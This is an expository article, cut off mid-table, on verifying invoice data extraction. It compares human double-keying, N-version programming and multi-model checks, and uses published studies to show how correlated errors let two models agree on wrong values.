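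Code can check for each of the 1,000 identifiers in the file list and each of the six fields in the schema, so most of the invoice job requires no open questions. Listing first and checking afterwards is more useful when the number of items is unknown, as with the line items on an invoice. The model can list the items before extracting their details, and code can check that the amounts add up to the net total.

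### What the checks cost

With caching, repeating the instructions in all 1,000 calls costs about as much as 200,000 ordinary input tokens. Quotations can cost more. Six 15-token quotations per invoice add 90,000 output tokens, which cost as much as 450,000 input tokens if the price per output token is five times higher. Asking for quotations only for the invoice number and the total would cut this cost by two thirds and still catch the swap.

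Separate calls also lose context that some tasks need. A model that sees only one file per call cannot match a credit note to its invoice or recognize that "Smith Ltd" and "J. Smith Limited" are the same supplier. Code can find repeated invoice numbers in the finished table, but matching variations of a name is harder.

Shankar and colleagues faced this problem with police records, in which the same officer might appear as "Officer Smith" in one file and "J. Smith" in another. DocETL's "resolve" operation compares such names and chooses one form, and its "reduce" operation then processes all the documents about that officer together. When a document runs to hundreds of pages, the output may omit some incidents even if each call handles only one file. DocETL can split such a document into chunks, process each chunk with its neighbours as context, and merge the results. Putting several records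 into one prompt brings back the risk of leakage, so it makes sense to extract and check each file separately before combining anything.

On four tasks, DocETL's output was 21% to 80% more accurate than that of well-engineered baselines. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025) describes DocETL's successor, MOAR, which was 27% more accurate on average than the next best optimiser across six workloads. MOAR also matched that optimiser's best accuracy at 55% of the cost. Shankar and colleagues note that earlier systems already made one call per document, and much of what DocETL adds is a way to split up calls that give the model too much to do. These results therefore don't show that one call per file is better than batches.

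DocETL also relies on a model to choose between ways of breaking up the work. The model judges sample outputs with questions such as whether a summary includes every instance of misconduct. The models in Fox and colleagues' tests did little better than guessing on a similar open question, so DocETL may choose a method that leaves things out. A company could compare methods more reliably by testing them on a few dozen invoices that someone has entered by hand.

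## Double-keying by people, and why it worked

Offices used double-keying long before software could read an invoice. It can catch errors that code misses, such as a delivery date entered as the invoice date. A second person who reads the same invoice may pick the right date, and the mismatch between the two entries exposes the error.

### From punched cards to clinical trials

When offices stored data on punched cards, one operator punched the data into the cards. A second operator then retyped it from the same papers on a verifier, which compared each keystroke with the holes and stopped at any difference. Clinical trials later used this method, called double data entry, for the paper forms that record each patient's results. Archives have digitized old books by having two typists key the same text. In systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question, two researchers often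 independently extract the numbers from each study.

For the invoice job, the procedure would be:

1. Two people receive the same 1,000 invoices and the same written instructions.
2. Each types the six fields into a separate table, without seeing the other's work.
3. A program compares the two tables and lists every field in which they differ.
4. A third person looks up each of those fields on the invoice and enters the correct value. This step is called adjudication.

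If one table has 1,480.00 and the other has 1,840.00, only the invoice can show which is right. The two entries also have to be kept separate until they are compared. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines that kept the two entries in separate databases.

### How many errors people make

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, combined error rates from studies published between 1978 and 2008:

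| Method | Share of values wrong | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding values in medical records | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% |
| Single entry from a form | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% |
| Double entry from a form | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% |

On the 6,000 invoice values, single entry would leave about 17 errors and double entry about 8. But all but eight of the papers reported only a single project's error rate, with no comparison group. Teams that pay for double entry may also be more careful in other ways, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from typing the values twice.

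In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to type 30 data sheets once, type them once and check them by eye, or type them twice. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry, and was not significantly better than no check. A person checking by eye has to notice each error, and nothing flags the ones they miss. With double entry, a lapse in either version usually produces a mismatch that the program finds.

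In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), checking by eye left only 2.4 times as many errors as double entry, so the factor of 30 does not apply generally. Double entry took 45% longer than checking by eye.

*A comparison of error detection rates* (2003) tested the methods on real forms from a Japanese registry of kidney transplants. Two operators had typed 104,720 fields and got 358 wrong, or 0.34%. The registry then compared double entry with a method in which one person reads the typed data aloud and another follows on the form. The table shows the share of the errors that each check found:

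| Check | By a different operator | By the same operator |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 88.3% | 69.0% |
| Reading aloud | 59.5% | 39.9% |

A second typing by a different operator therefore missed 42 of the 358 errors, and one by the same operator missed 111.

### Why typing slips rarely coincide

Double entry works because typing slips are rare and scattered. A second typist who gets 0.34% of fields wrong at random would make a mistake in only about one of the 358 fields the first typist got wrong. Even then, the two would probably type different wrong characters, so the comparison would still show a difference.

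The 42 missed errors are far more than chance would produce. Most were probably shared errors, in which both people enter the same wrong value. Handwriting is a likely cause, since two people can easily read the same badly written 7 as a 1. Someone who has misread it once is even more likely to do so again, which would explain why the same operator keying the data twice missed so many more errors.

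Neighbouring entries can also lead people to the same misreading. Shigemori (2017) had people copy ten handwritten percentages. The seventh was identical for everyone, but the context differed. The experiments showed that a pattern in earlier numbers can cause people to misread a later one. Two typists who work through the same pile in the same order see the same patterns, so they can make the same mistake.

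Comparing two typists' entries can't catch an error that appears in both. If the supplier printed the wrong total, both typists will copy it. If the instructions ask for "the date" and the invoice has two, both may wrongly choose the delivery date.

This makes it risky to treat agreement as accuracy, a distinction that Garza and colleagues also stress. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports mismatches in up to 2.12% of values at four study sites, and a "final" error rate of 0% after supervisors had corrected them. The 0% means only that no mismatches remained, and it doesn't count errors that were the same in both entries.

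### Extracting data takes more judgement than typing

A researcher who extracts results from a published study may have to choose between several outcomes, dates and patient groups. Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues describe the usual method in *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*. Two reviewers extract the data separately, then settle differences by discussion or with a third person. Having one reviewer extract the data and another check them takes less work.

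In randomised trials, double extraction has produced only slightly fewer errors than extraction with a check. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites two such trials. Error rates were 14.5% for double extraction and 17.7% for extraction with a check in a 2006 trial by Buscemi's group, and 15% and 16% in a later trial by Li's group. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) gives the risk difference in the 2006 trial as 21.7%, but that is the relative difference. The absolute difference is 3.2 percentage points.

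Checking by eye thus comes much closer to double work here than it did in Barchard and Pace's experiment, possibly because many extraction errors are wrong choices rather than slips. Two people working separately can make the same wrong choice, but a checker who goes back to the study may question it.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much a second extraction helps when nothing else checks the first. They had 99 postgraduate students extract four numbers from each of 20 medical trials: the sizes of two patient groups and how many people in each had a particular side effect. Then 43 pairs of students compared their answers and agreed on a final version. The share of wrong values fell from 35.2% to 22.4%.

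If the students' errors had been independent and they had settled every disagreement correctly, only about 12% of the values would have stayed wrong. So the students must have made many of the same mistakes, settled disagreements wrongly, or both. No group spent the extra time rechecking its own work, so some of the improvement may come simply from looking again.

The comparison did not reduce errors in which students attached a number to the wrong patient group. These errors affected 10.2% of the extractions before the comparison and 12.7% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that students concentrated on whether the numbers were right and overlooked which group they belonged to. In the invoice job, two people could similarly agree on 1,480.00 and both enter it as the net amount when it is the total.

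### When a second entry isn't worth the cost

Typing every value a second time takes just as long whether it finds many errors or few. At the kidney registry's error rate, the first typist would get about 20 of the 6,000 invoice values wrong, and a second would expose about 18 of those errors. At five seconds per value, the second entry takes more than eight hours, or nearly half an hour per error found. That time is well spent if an error sends a large payment to the wrong supplier, but hard to justify if it only puts a wrong date in an archive.

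Some research groups have decided against double entry. The unit that ran the ICON6 cancer trial uses single entry by trained staff, with automatic checks. According to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, the unit concluded that with these measures in place, doubling the entry time would add little accuracy. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry removed errors in four drug trials but had little effect on their results.

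The team running the vaccine trial in the Philippines reviewed double entry after a year because the errors had been very minor, but kept it. Error rates had taken six or seven months to settle, and they remained high on some forms, including the one for serious adverse events. A short pilot could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the second entry was worthwhile.

Some compromises take less work than having two people enter everything. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposes checking a sample of the records under a continuous sampling plan. In the standard version, the checker starts by checking every record, switches to a fraction after a long run without errors, and returns to every record when an error turns up. Mathes and colleagues suggest saving double extraction for the numbers on which a review's conclusions depend. They found only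 one study that compared the methods, so their evidence is limited.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers hoped to gain reliability in a similar way through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. The usual reliability calculations assume that the programs fail independently.

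Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 true-or-false results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

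The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given the individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed on all of those inputs, although less than one joint failure would be expected if their failures were independent. Another Californian program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any of the nine from Virginia. These counts include cases in which two programs gave different wrong answers, so comparing the outputs would have exposed some of the joint failures.

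The mistakes in the programs help explain the pattern. One programmer wrote `y[i]` where `y[j]` belonged, much like a typist's slip. The shared mistakes were mostly subtler, and came from programmers who worked separately but misunderstood the same mathematics. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared mistakes.

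Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students disputed the result. They argued that a small class project without a prescribed development method or adequate testing was not a fair trial. In their own experiment, the programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA group had counted identical faults and had never tested whether failures were independent. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and joint failures are what matter when a system compares outputs. This answers the claim that the UCLA results contradicted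 theirs, but it doesn't show that a stricter development method would make no difference.

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson comes from a later experiment led by NASA, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. One of the critics took part. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, tests on 921,000 inputs again showed that the programs' failures were not independent. These experiments all used students and fairly small programs, so they can't show how strong the effect is in industry.

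Separate versions still helped. When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001, so the groups failed more than 30 times as often as they would have with independent failures.

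## What agreement between two models proves

Two models can make the same error, just as two typists can, and comparing their tables doesn't reveal it. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing historical documents, argues that shared errors are negligible if the models fail independently. The reasoning is sound, but models don't fail independently, so the number of hidden errors depends on how correlated their errors are.

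### Counting the errors that both models make

A co-failure is a value that both models get wrong, whether or not their answers match. If one model gets a share p₁ of the values wrong and the other a share p₂, independent errors would produce co-failures on a share p₁p₂. The error correlation r measures how far the actual share of co-failures departs from p₁p₂. It is the ordinary correlation between two columns, one per model, with 1 for each value the model gets wrong and 0 for each one it gets right. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same values.

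A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Here the covariance is the co-failure rate minus p₁p₂, and each column has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

co-failure rate = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model gets 5% of the 6,000 invoice values wrong, or 300 values. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the values, or 15. If their errors are correlated with r = 0.4, the correlation adds 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.9 percentage points, which brings the total to 2.15%, or 129 values.

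The co-failure rate can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because every value that both models get wrong is one the better model gets wrong. In this example, they can both be wrong on at most 300 values. If the better model got only 2% wrong, the maximum would be 120 values, and r could not exceed about 0.62.

A comparison still flags a co-failure if the two wrong answers differ. Let s be the chance that they match. The shared error rate is then s times the co-failure rate, and the models disagree on a share p₁ + p₂ − (1 + s) × co-failure rate of the values. For the invoices:

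| r | s | Both wrong | Shared errors | Disagreements | Agreed values that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15 | 15 | 570 | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 129 | 32 | 439 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 129 | 129 | 342 | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 243 | 243 | 114 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 300 | 300 | 0 | 5.0% |

If wrong answers always match, raising the correlation between the models' errors from 0 to 0.4 cuts disagreements from 570 to 342 but raises hidden errors from 15 to 129. An accounts department that saw only the number of disagreements would prefer the worse result. Agreement is still useful at r = 0.4, because an agreed value is wrong 2.3% of the time, compared with 5% for a single model's value.

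### What the number of disagreements can show

If each field has one correct value, every disagreement involves at least one wrong answer. So 342 disagreements mean the two models made at least 342 errors between them, and one of them made at least 171. The number of disagreements sets no upper limit on the number of errors, because two models that make the same errors never disagree.

Gun (2026) proves this more generally in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*. Gun treats each answer as the correct value, plus an error that all the models share, plus an error specific to one model. Subtracting one model's answer from another's removes both the correct value and the shared error. Agreement rates depend only on these differences, so they stay the same however large the shared error is. For example, if the instructions ask for "the date" and both models wrongly enter the delivery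 date, better instructions could correct hundreds of rows without changing the agreement rate.

More elaborate statistics on the same outputs don't solve the problem. Gun had four models look for a certain kind of loan condition in company filings, then fitted a standard statistical model that estimates accuracy from the pattern of votes. The statistical model estimated a chance below 0.01% that a filing contained such a condition when all four had found nothing. Other models then read a sample of the filings in full and found conditions that all four had missed.

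Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave models pairs of statements in which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. On three sets of such pairs, typically 8% to 37% of the answers two models agreed on were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false.

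A similar check works for invoice amounts, because the net amount and tax should add up to the total. If both models report a net amount of 1,000, tax of 200 and a total of 1,020, they share an error in at least one figure, unless the supplier added up wrongly. If both enter the delivery date as the invoice date, no other field reveals the error.

### How strongly models' errors correlate

Several studies have measured r by comparing models' answers with an answer key. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested models as judges. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on exam and programming problems.

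| Measured by | Models | Task | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | Judging | 0.21 |
| Chen | 52 | Multiple-choice science questions | 0.25 |
| Chen | 18 | Programming problems | 0.27 |
| Kohli | 9 | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 |
| Chen | 67 | Competition mathematics | 0.53 |

The 0.4 in the invoice example is therefore within the measured range, although none of these tasks involves copying values. Human typists' errors seem to be less correlated. Two operators at the Japanese kidney transplant registry shared 42 of 358 errors, which implies a correlation of about 0.11 if they were equally accurate and their wrong entries always matched. For one operator typing everything twice, the same calculation gives about 0.31.

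In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead measured s, the chance that two wrong answers match. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results. In Helm, which covers 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In HuggingFace's collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

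More accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often. On Helm, if two models were both one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On HuggingFace, higher accuracy added about 5 points and coming from the same company added about 7.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

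More accurate models can make more similar mistakes and still leave fewer errors hidden, because they make fewer mistakes overall. If both invoice models improved from 5% wrong to 2% and the correlation between their errors rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the number of invoices both got wrong would fall from 129 to 73. But those invoices would make up 61% of each model's errors instead of 43%, so a second model would expose a smaller share of the errors.

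Faulty answer keys inflate all these measurements. If the key is wrong and every model is right, the question is counted as one that every model got wrong with the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found seven questions in a well-known test on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

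The same doubt applies to data that people have extracted by hand. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with a human dataset on 536 published disease models. On one field, the two AI models matched the human answers 77.6% and 80.0% of the time but matched each other 87.1% of the time. Both can have matched the human answer on at most 77.6% of the papers, so on at least 9.5% they gave the same answer as each other but a different one from the human. The paper suggests that inconsistent human answers are the more likely reason, but says that the AI models may share training data or that the prompt or the PDF reader may have caused the same errors in both.

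Errors in the reference answers don't explain all of the correlation between models' errors, though. Gun asked twelve models whether each of 500 documents contained a binding loan condition, and compared their answers with a stronger model's. For the median pair, both models differed from the stronger one 5.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At an error rate of about 10% each, which is typical of these models, that ratio corresponds to r ≈ 0.5. Gun then read 11 documents on which all twelve models gave the same answer and the stronger model disagreed. The stronger model was wrong on seven, but when its answers were corrected, the ratio barely changed, rising to 5.6.

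### Choosing a different model or a better one

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different developers, a common recommendation, did little to stop both from accepting the same false claims. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, mostly reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity rather than its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. On average, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors.

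Lower correlation helped so little partly because the error rates were high. Two models that each accept about a fifth of the false claims will both accept about 4% of them even if their errors are independent, and that 4% was roughly half of the false claims both models accepted. In the invoice example, independent errors would produce only 15 of the 129 co-failures. Lowering r there from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut co-failures by about a quarter, from 118 to 89, if the new model was equally accurate. Using a model from a different family may therefore help accurate extractors more than it helped the models in this experiment.

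It is still a mistake to accept a much weaker model for the sake of variety. The table keeps the first model at 5% wrong and changes the second, assuming that wrong answers always match:

| Second model's error rate | r | Both wrong | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 129 | 342 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 101 | 399 |
| 3% | 0.4 | 98 | 284 |
| 8% | 0.3 | 130 | 519 |

Replacing the second model with one that is less similar to the first but wrong 8% of the time leaves as many hidden errors as before and adds 177 disagreements to settle. A more accurate second model reduces both the hidden errors and the disagreements. Among the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so who developed the models is only a weak guide to how well a particular pair will work.

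### Running the same model twice

A second run of the same model is easy to arrange and can give different results, because models choose their tokens partly at random. Settings meant to remove this randomness may not work. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) ran one model twice on 50 court judgments with identical settings. The legal issues identified in the two runs matched with an F1 score of 78.3%, lower than the 88.1% between two human experts.

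A second run will repeat a misunderstanding that occurs every time, but it will repeat a slip that occurs once in a hundred runs only 1% of the time. More generally, suppose each value has its own chance q of being wrong in any one run, independently of the other run. Both runs are then wrong with probability q². Averaged over all the values, the rate at which both runs are wrong is p² plus the variance of q, where p is the average of q. The correlation between the two runs' errors is therefore r = variance of q / (p(1 − p)).

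For example, a model might get 240 invoice values wrong every time and make 60 random slips among the other 5,760. It would still be wrong on 300 values per run. Two runs would both be wrong on about 241 values, which gives r ≈ 0.79. Comparing the runs would expose nearly all the slips and none of the recurring errors.

Chen measured a similar correlation. The average error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. In the invoice example, if two wrong answers for the same item always matched, a second run of the same model would expose 57 of the first run's 300 errors, and a different model would expose 165.

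Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, repeated a real extraction job five times with each of seven models. The models had to find measurements of how calcium binds to a heart protein, along with the experimental conditions, in 18 papers. The table shows the percentage of values each model got right, and the percentage it got right in at least three of the five runs:

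| Model | Average run | Worst and best run | Right in at least three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 94.1–96.7 | 96.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.7 | 80.2–93.4 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6 | 89.4–92.7 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4 | 89.0–93.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 87.8 | 79.9–91.9 | 89.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.5 | 78.4–95.2 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 85.6 | 75.5–93.0 | 87.9 |

Across the models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. The average run got 10.9% of values wrong, so about 40% of the errors came from values that a model never got right. Taking the majority of five runs removed only about a fifth of the errors, because when a model usually gets a value wrong, the majority answer is wrong too. Repeating the job helped the inconsistent models most. Kimi K2.6 scored between 78% and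 80% in four runs and 95% in the other, so someone who ran it once could easily have misjudged it.

Gun's results also show how much of the disagreement between two models is random. One model, run again on 500 filings, changed its answer on 2.8%. It differed from three other models on an average of 5.3%. If the other models vary as much from run to run, about half of the disagreement between models would also appear between two runs of one model.

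*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model that repeats an answer is likely to be right. In the study, 53 graduate students drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. The most common answer was right in 52% of these consistent cases, compared with 48% of all cases, so consistency barely helped identify correct answers.

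Many of these errors recurred. For 28% of the questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 found it confident but wrong. Part of this consistency came from the test's format, since the models tended to avoid option D regardless of its content. Ding also had three Claude models answer 46 of the questions. When a Claude model and GPT-4.1 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15, 10 of 14 and 6 of 12 cases, depending on the Claude model. All three rates are above the 27% to 38% expected by chance, but the last is inconclusive because the sample is too small.

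Repeating a run can't remove an error the model makes every time, whether the task is GPQA or invoices. Invoices are far easier than GPQA, though, so the share of repeated answers that are wrong should be lower than 48%.

### Why a third model may not help

A company could run a third model on all the invoices and accept only values on which all three agree. Or it could take the answer that two of the three give. Suppose that each model gets 300 values wrong, that r is 0.4 for every pair, and that wrong answers to the same value always match. Each pair is then wrong together on 129 values. This still doesn't determine how often all three are wrong together:

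| | The same 129 values defeat all three | No value defeats all three |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per model | 300 | 300 |
| Values that each pair gets wrong | 129 | 129 |
| Values with any disagreement | 513 | 513 |
| Wrong values on which all three agree | 129 | 0 |
| Wrong values after a majority vote | 129 | 387 |

If all three models get the same 129 values wrong, adding the third model exposes no further hidden errors and creates 171 more disagreements to settle. If there is no value that all three get wrong, accepting only unanimous answers removes every error, but a majority vote leaves 387, more than any of the models made alone, because two wrong models outvote a right one. The pairwise correlations and the number of disagreements are the same in both situations, so they can't be used to tell which one applies.

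Chen proves that pairwise correlation determines the co-failure rate for two models but not for three or more. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models tested were wrong, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The prediction was right for two models, but the gap between the predicted and observed rates grew as Chen added more. Because 17 is a small count, the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The gap probably arises because some problems are too hard for almost every model. Invoices could produce the same pattern if, for example, a coffee stain over the total made almost every model misread it.

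This limit is often expressed as the number of effective votes, which is how many independent models would carry as much information as the actual group. For k models with an average correlation r, it is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). Kohli's nine models with r = 0.39 were worth 2.2 votes, and Hossain and colleagues' ten models with r = 0.21 were worth about 3.5. At r = 0.4, two models are worth 1.4 votes, three are worth 1.7, and no number of models can exceed 1/r, or 2.5.

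In Kohli's test, nine models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine differed from the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. The vote of all nine matched it on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. But many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and individual models differed from the human majority about a third of the time, so these figures are weak evidence about jobs with a clear right answer.

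Majority votes can do worse than a single good model. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On average, the vote was 2 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on an easier set of questions and 10 points less accurate on a harder set. This happened because two weaker models often outvoted the best one. But when the models were about equally good, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

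A vote also fails when the same misreading affects most of the sources. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) discusses this problem in datasets compiled from published papers. Isolated errors get outvoted, but a misread unit convention can recur so often that wrong values outnumber right ones, and statistics alone can't then show which are wrong. Three models can likewise agree on a wrong answer if they all work from the same faulty text extraction.

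Using a third model only to settle disagreements is cheaper, but it leaves every error the first two models share in place, because the third model never checks the values they agree on. It may also pick the wrong value when they disagree, a mistake that a person who looks at the invoice can usually avoid.

### From exam questions to invoices

Most of these measurements come from questions with two to ten possible answers. An amount on an invoice could be wrong in thousands of ways, so two random slips will almost never match. Evidence from tasks with many possible answers partly supports this:

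- In *Consensus Entropy* (2025), several models read text from the same images. Their correct readings converged and their errors diverged.
- *VERDICT* (2026) compared up to four programs that read drawings of chemical structures. A randomly chosen correct reading had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time. Repeating one program was less useful, and the program that repeated itself most often was the least informative.
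- Ding also tested mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPT-4.1 was right on only 17% of them, but its most common answer made up just 46% of its attempts on average, compared with 89% on the four-option questions. Its errors were much easier to notice.

Models can give the same wrong answer even when the number of possible answers is almost unlimited. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) collected items that models made up when writing code with libraries in the Rust programming language. More than one model invented the same item in 55% of cases involving modules, which are named parts of a library, and in 25% of other cases.

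Open questions can also make co-failures, where every model is wrong, more common. Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions, first with answer options and then without. At least one model was right on every question when the options were included, but all the models were wrong on the same 10 when they were removed. Options allow lucky guesses, so removing them raises the co-failure rate but also makes matching wrong answers less likely. Comparing the models' answers would still have flagged any of the 10 on which they differed.

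For invoices, the number of plausible wrong answers matters more than the number of possible ones. A model that gets the date wrong will probably pick another date on the page, and there may be only two or three. Models that overlook the tax will probably all write "not found". For such errors, s could be close to 100%. For a transposed digit, s should be close to zero, unless both models received the same faulty text.

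The errors that accurate models still make may be mostly ones that two models are likely to share. In Romanov and colleagues' experiment, the models got the two measured values right in more than 99% of cases, but identified the type of protein preparation correctly in only 80.7%. Getting the type wrong means choosing the wrong category from a short list rather than miscopying a value, so two models may well make the same mistake. If the same is true of invoices, two good models will rarely agree on a mistyped amount but may often agree on the wrong one of two dates.

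The measured correlations therefore don't give a hidden error rate for a folder of invoices. They are strong enough that 15 is not a safe assumption, but the true number could be well below 129 if most errors are slips. The only way to find out is to check some of the values both models agreed on against the invoices.

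## Two-model extraction tested on real documents

In four studies, researchers gave several models the same extraction job and checked the answers the models agreed on against a reference. Three studies used medical papers and one used company filings.

### An early test on cancer trials

The earliest of the four is from 2024. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* describes how GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time, extracted 23 values from each of 22 publications on prostate cancer trials. The researchers refined their prompts on five publications and tested them on the other 17.

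When the two models disagreed, each received the other's answer and had to check it against the publication. The 17 held-out publications produced 391 pairs of answers:

| Pairs of answers | Number | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed at once | 342 | 94% |
| Disagreed at first | 49 | GPT-4-turbo 41%, Claude 50% |
| Of these, agreed after the exchange | 25 | 76% |
| Of these, still disagreed | 24 | GPT-4-turbo 18%, Claude 45% |

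Across all 391 values, GPT-4-turbo was right on 89% and Claude on 90%. Answers on which the two models agreed were more reliable, but about 21 of those 342 answers (6%) were still wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about four values.

The exchange of answers helped less than it seems, because the 76% covers only the 25 pairs that converged, which were probably the easier ones. A user who took Claude's answer for the other 24 would have had about 30 of the 49 right, compared with about 25 before the exchange. About six of the 25 converged answers were wrong, and a reviewer who checked only the remaining disagreements would miss them. The reviewer's list would shrink from 49 values to 24, but the number of errors missed would rise from about 21 to 27.

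A model that sees an existing answer may accept it too readily. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of data from ten documents and asked a model to check it. The model confirmed nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also missed every swapped row and column, 40 wrong cells in all, and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. Swapped rows are a form of leakage between records, so this kind of check could miss a type of error that double-keying is meant to catch.

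The cancer study was small and covered one disease. Its two runs were not fully separate, because GPT-4-turbo converted both models' raw answers into the final format. The results also show why a test needs documents that were not used to write the prompts. On the five publications used to write them, the models agreed on 96% of values, and 99% of those were correct.

### Newer models that failed on the same fields

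In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models extracted 48 fields from each of eight papers on repeat knee ligament surgery in children and teenagers, or 384 fields in total. To produce the reference answers, two medical students extracted the same data separately and settled their differences, and a surgical resident verified the result. The resident then graded each model's answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

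According to the abstract, at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields, or 95.1%, but the cells in the results table add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%. The counts for each type of field given in the text add up to the same lower total. The higher figure is also incompatible with the reported range for individual papers, 72.9% to 95.8%. If one of the eight papers scored 72.9% and the other seven all scored 95.8%, the average would be 92.9%.

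The same table shows how often the models failed together:

| | Gemini fully correct | Gemini not fully correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
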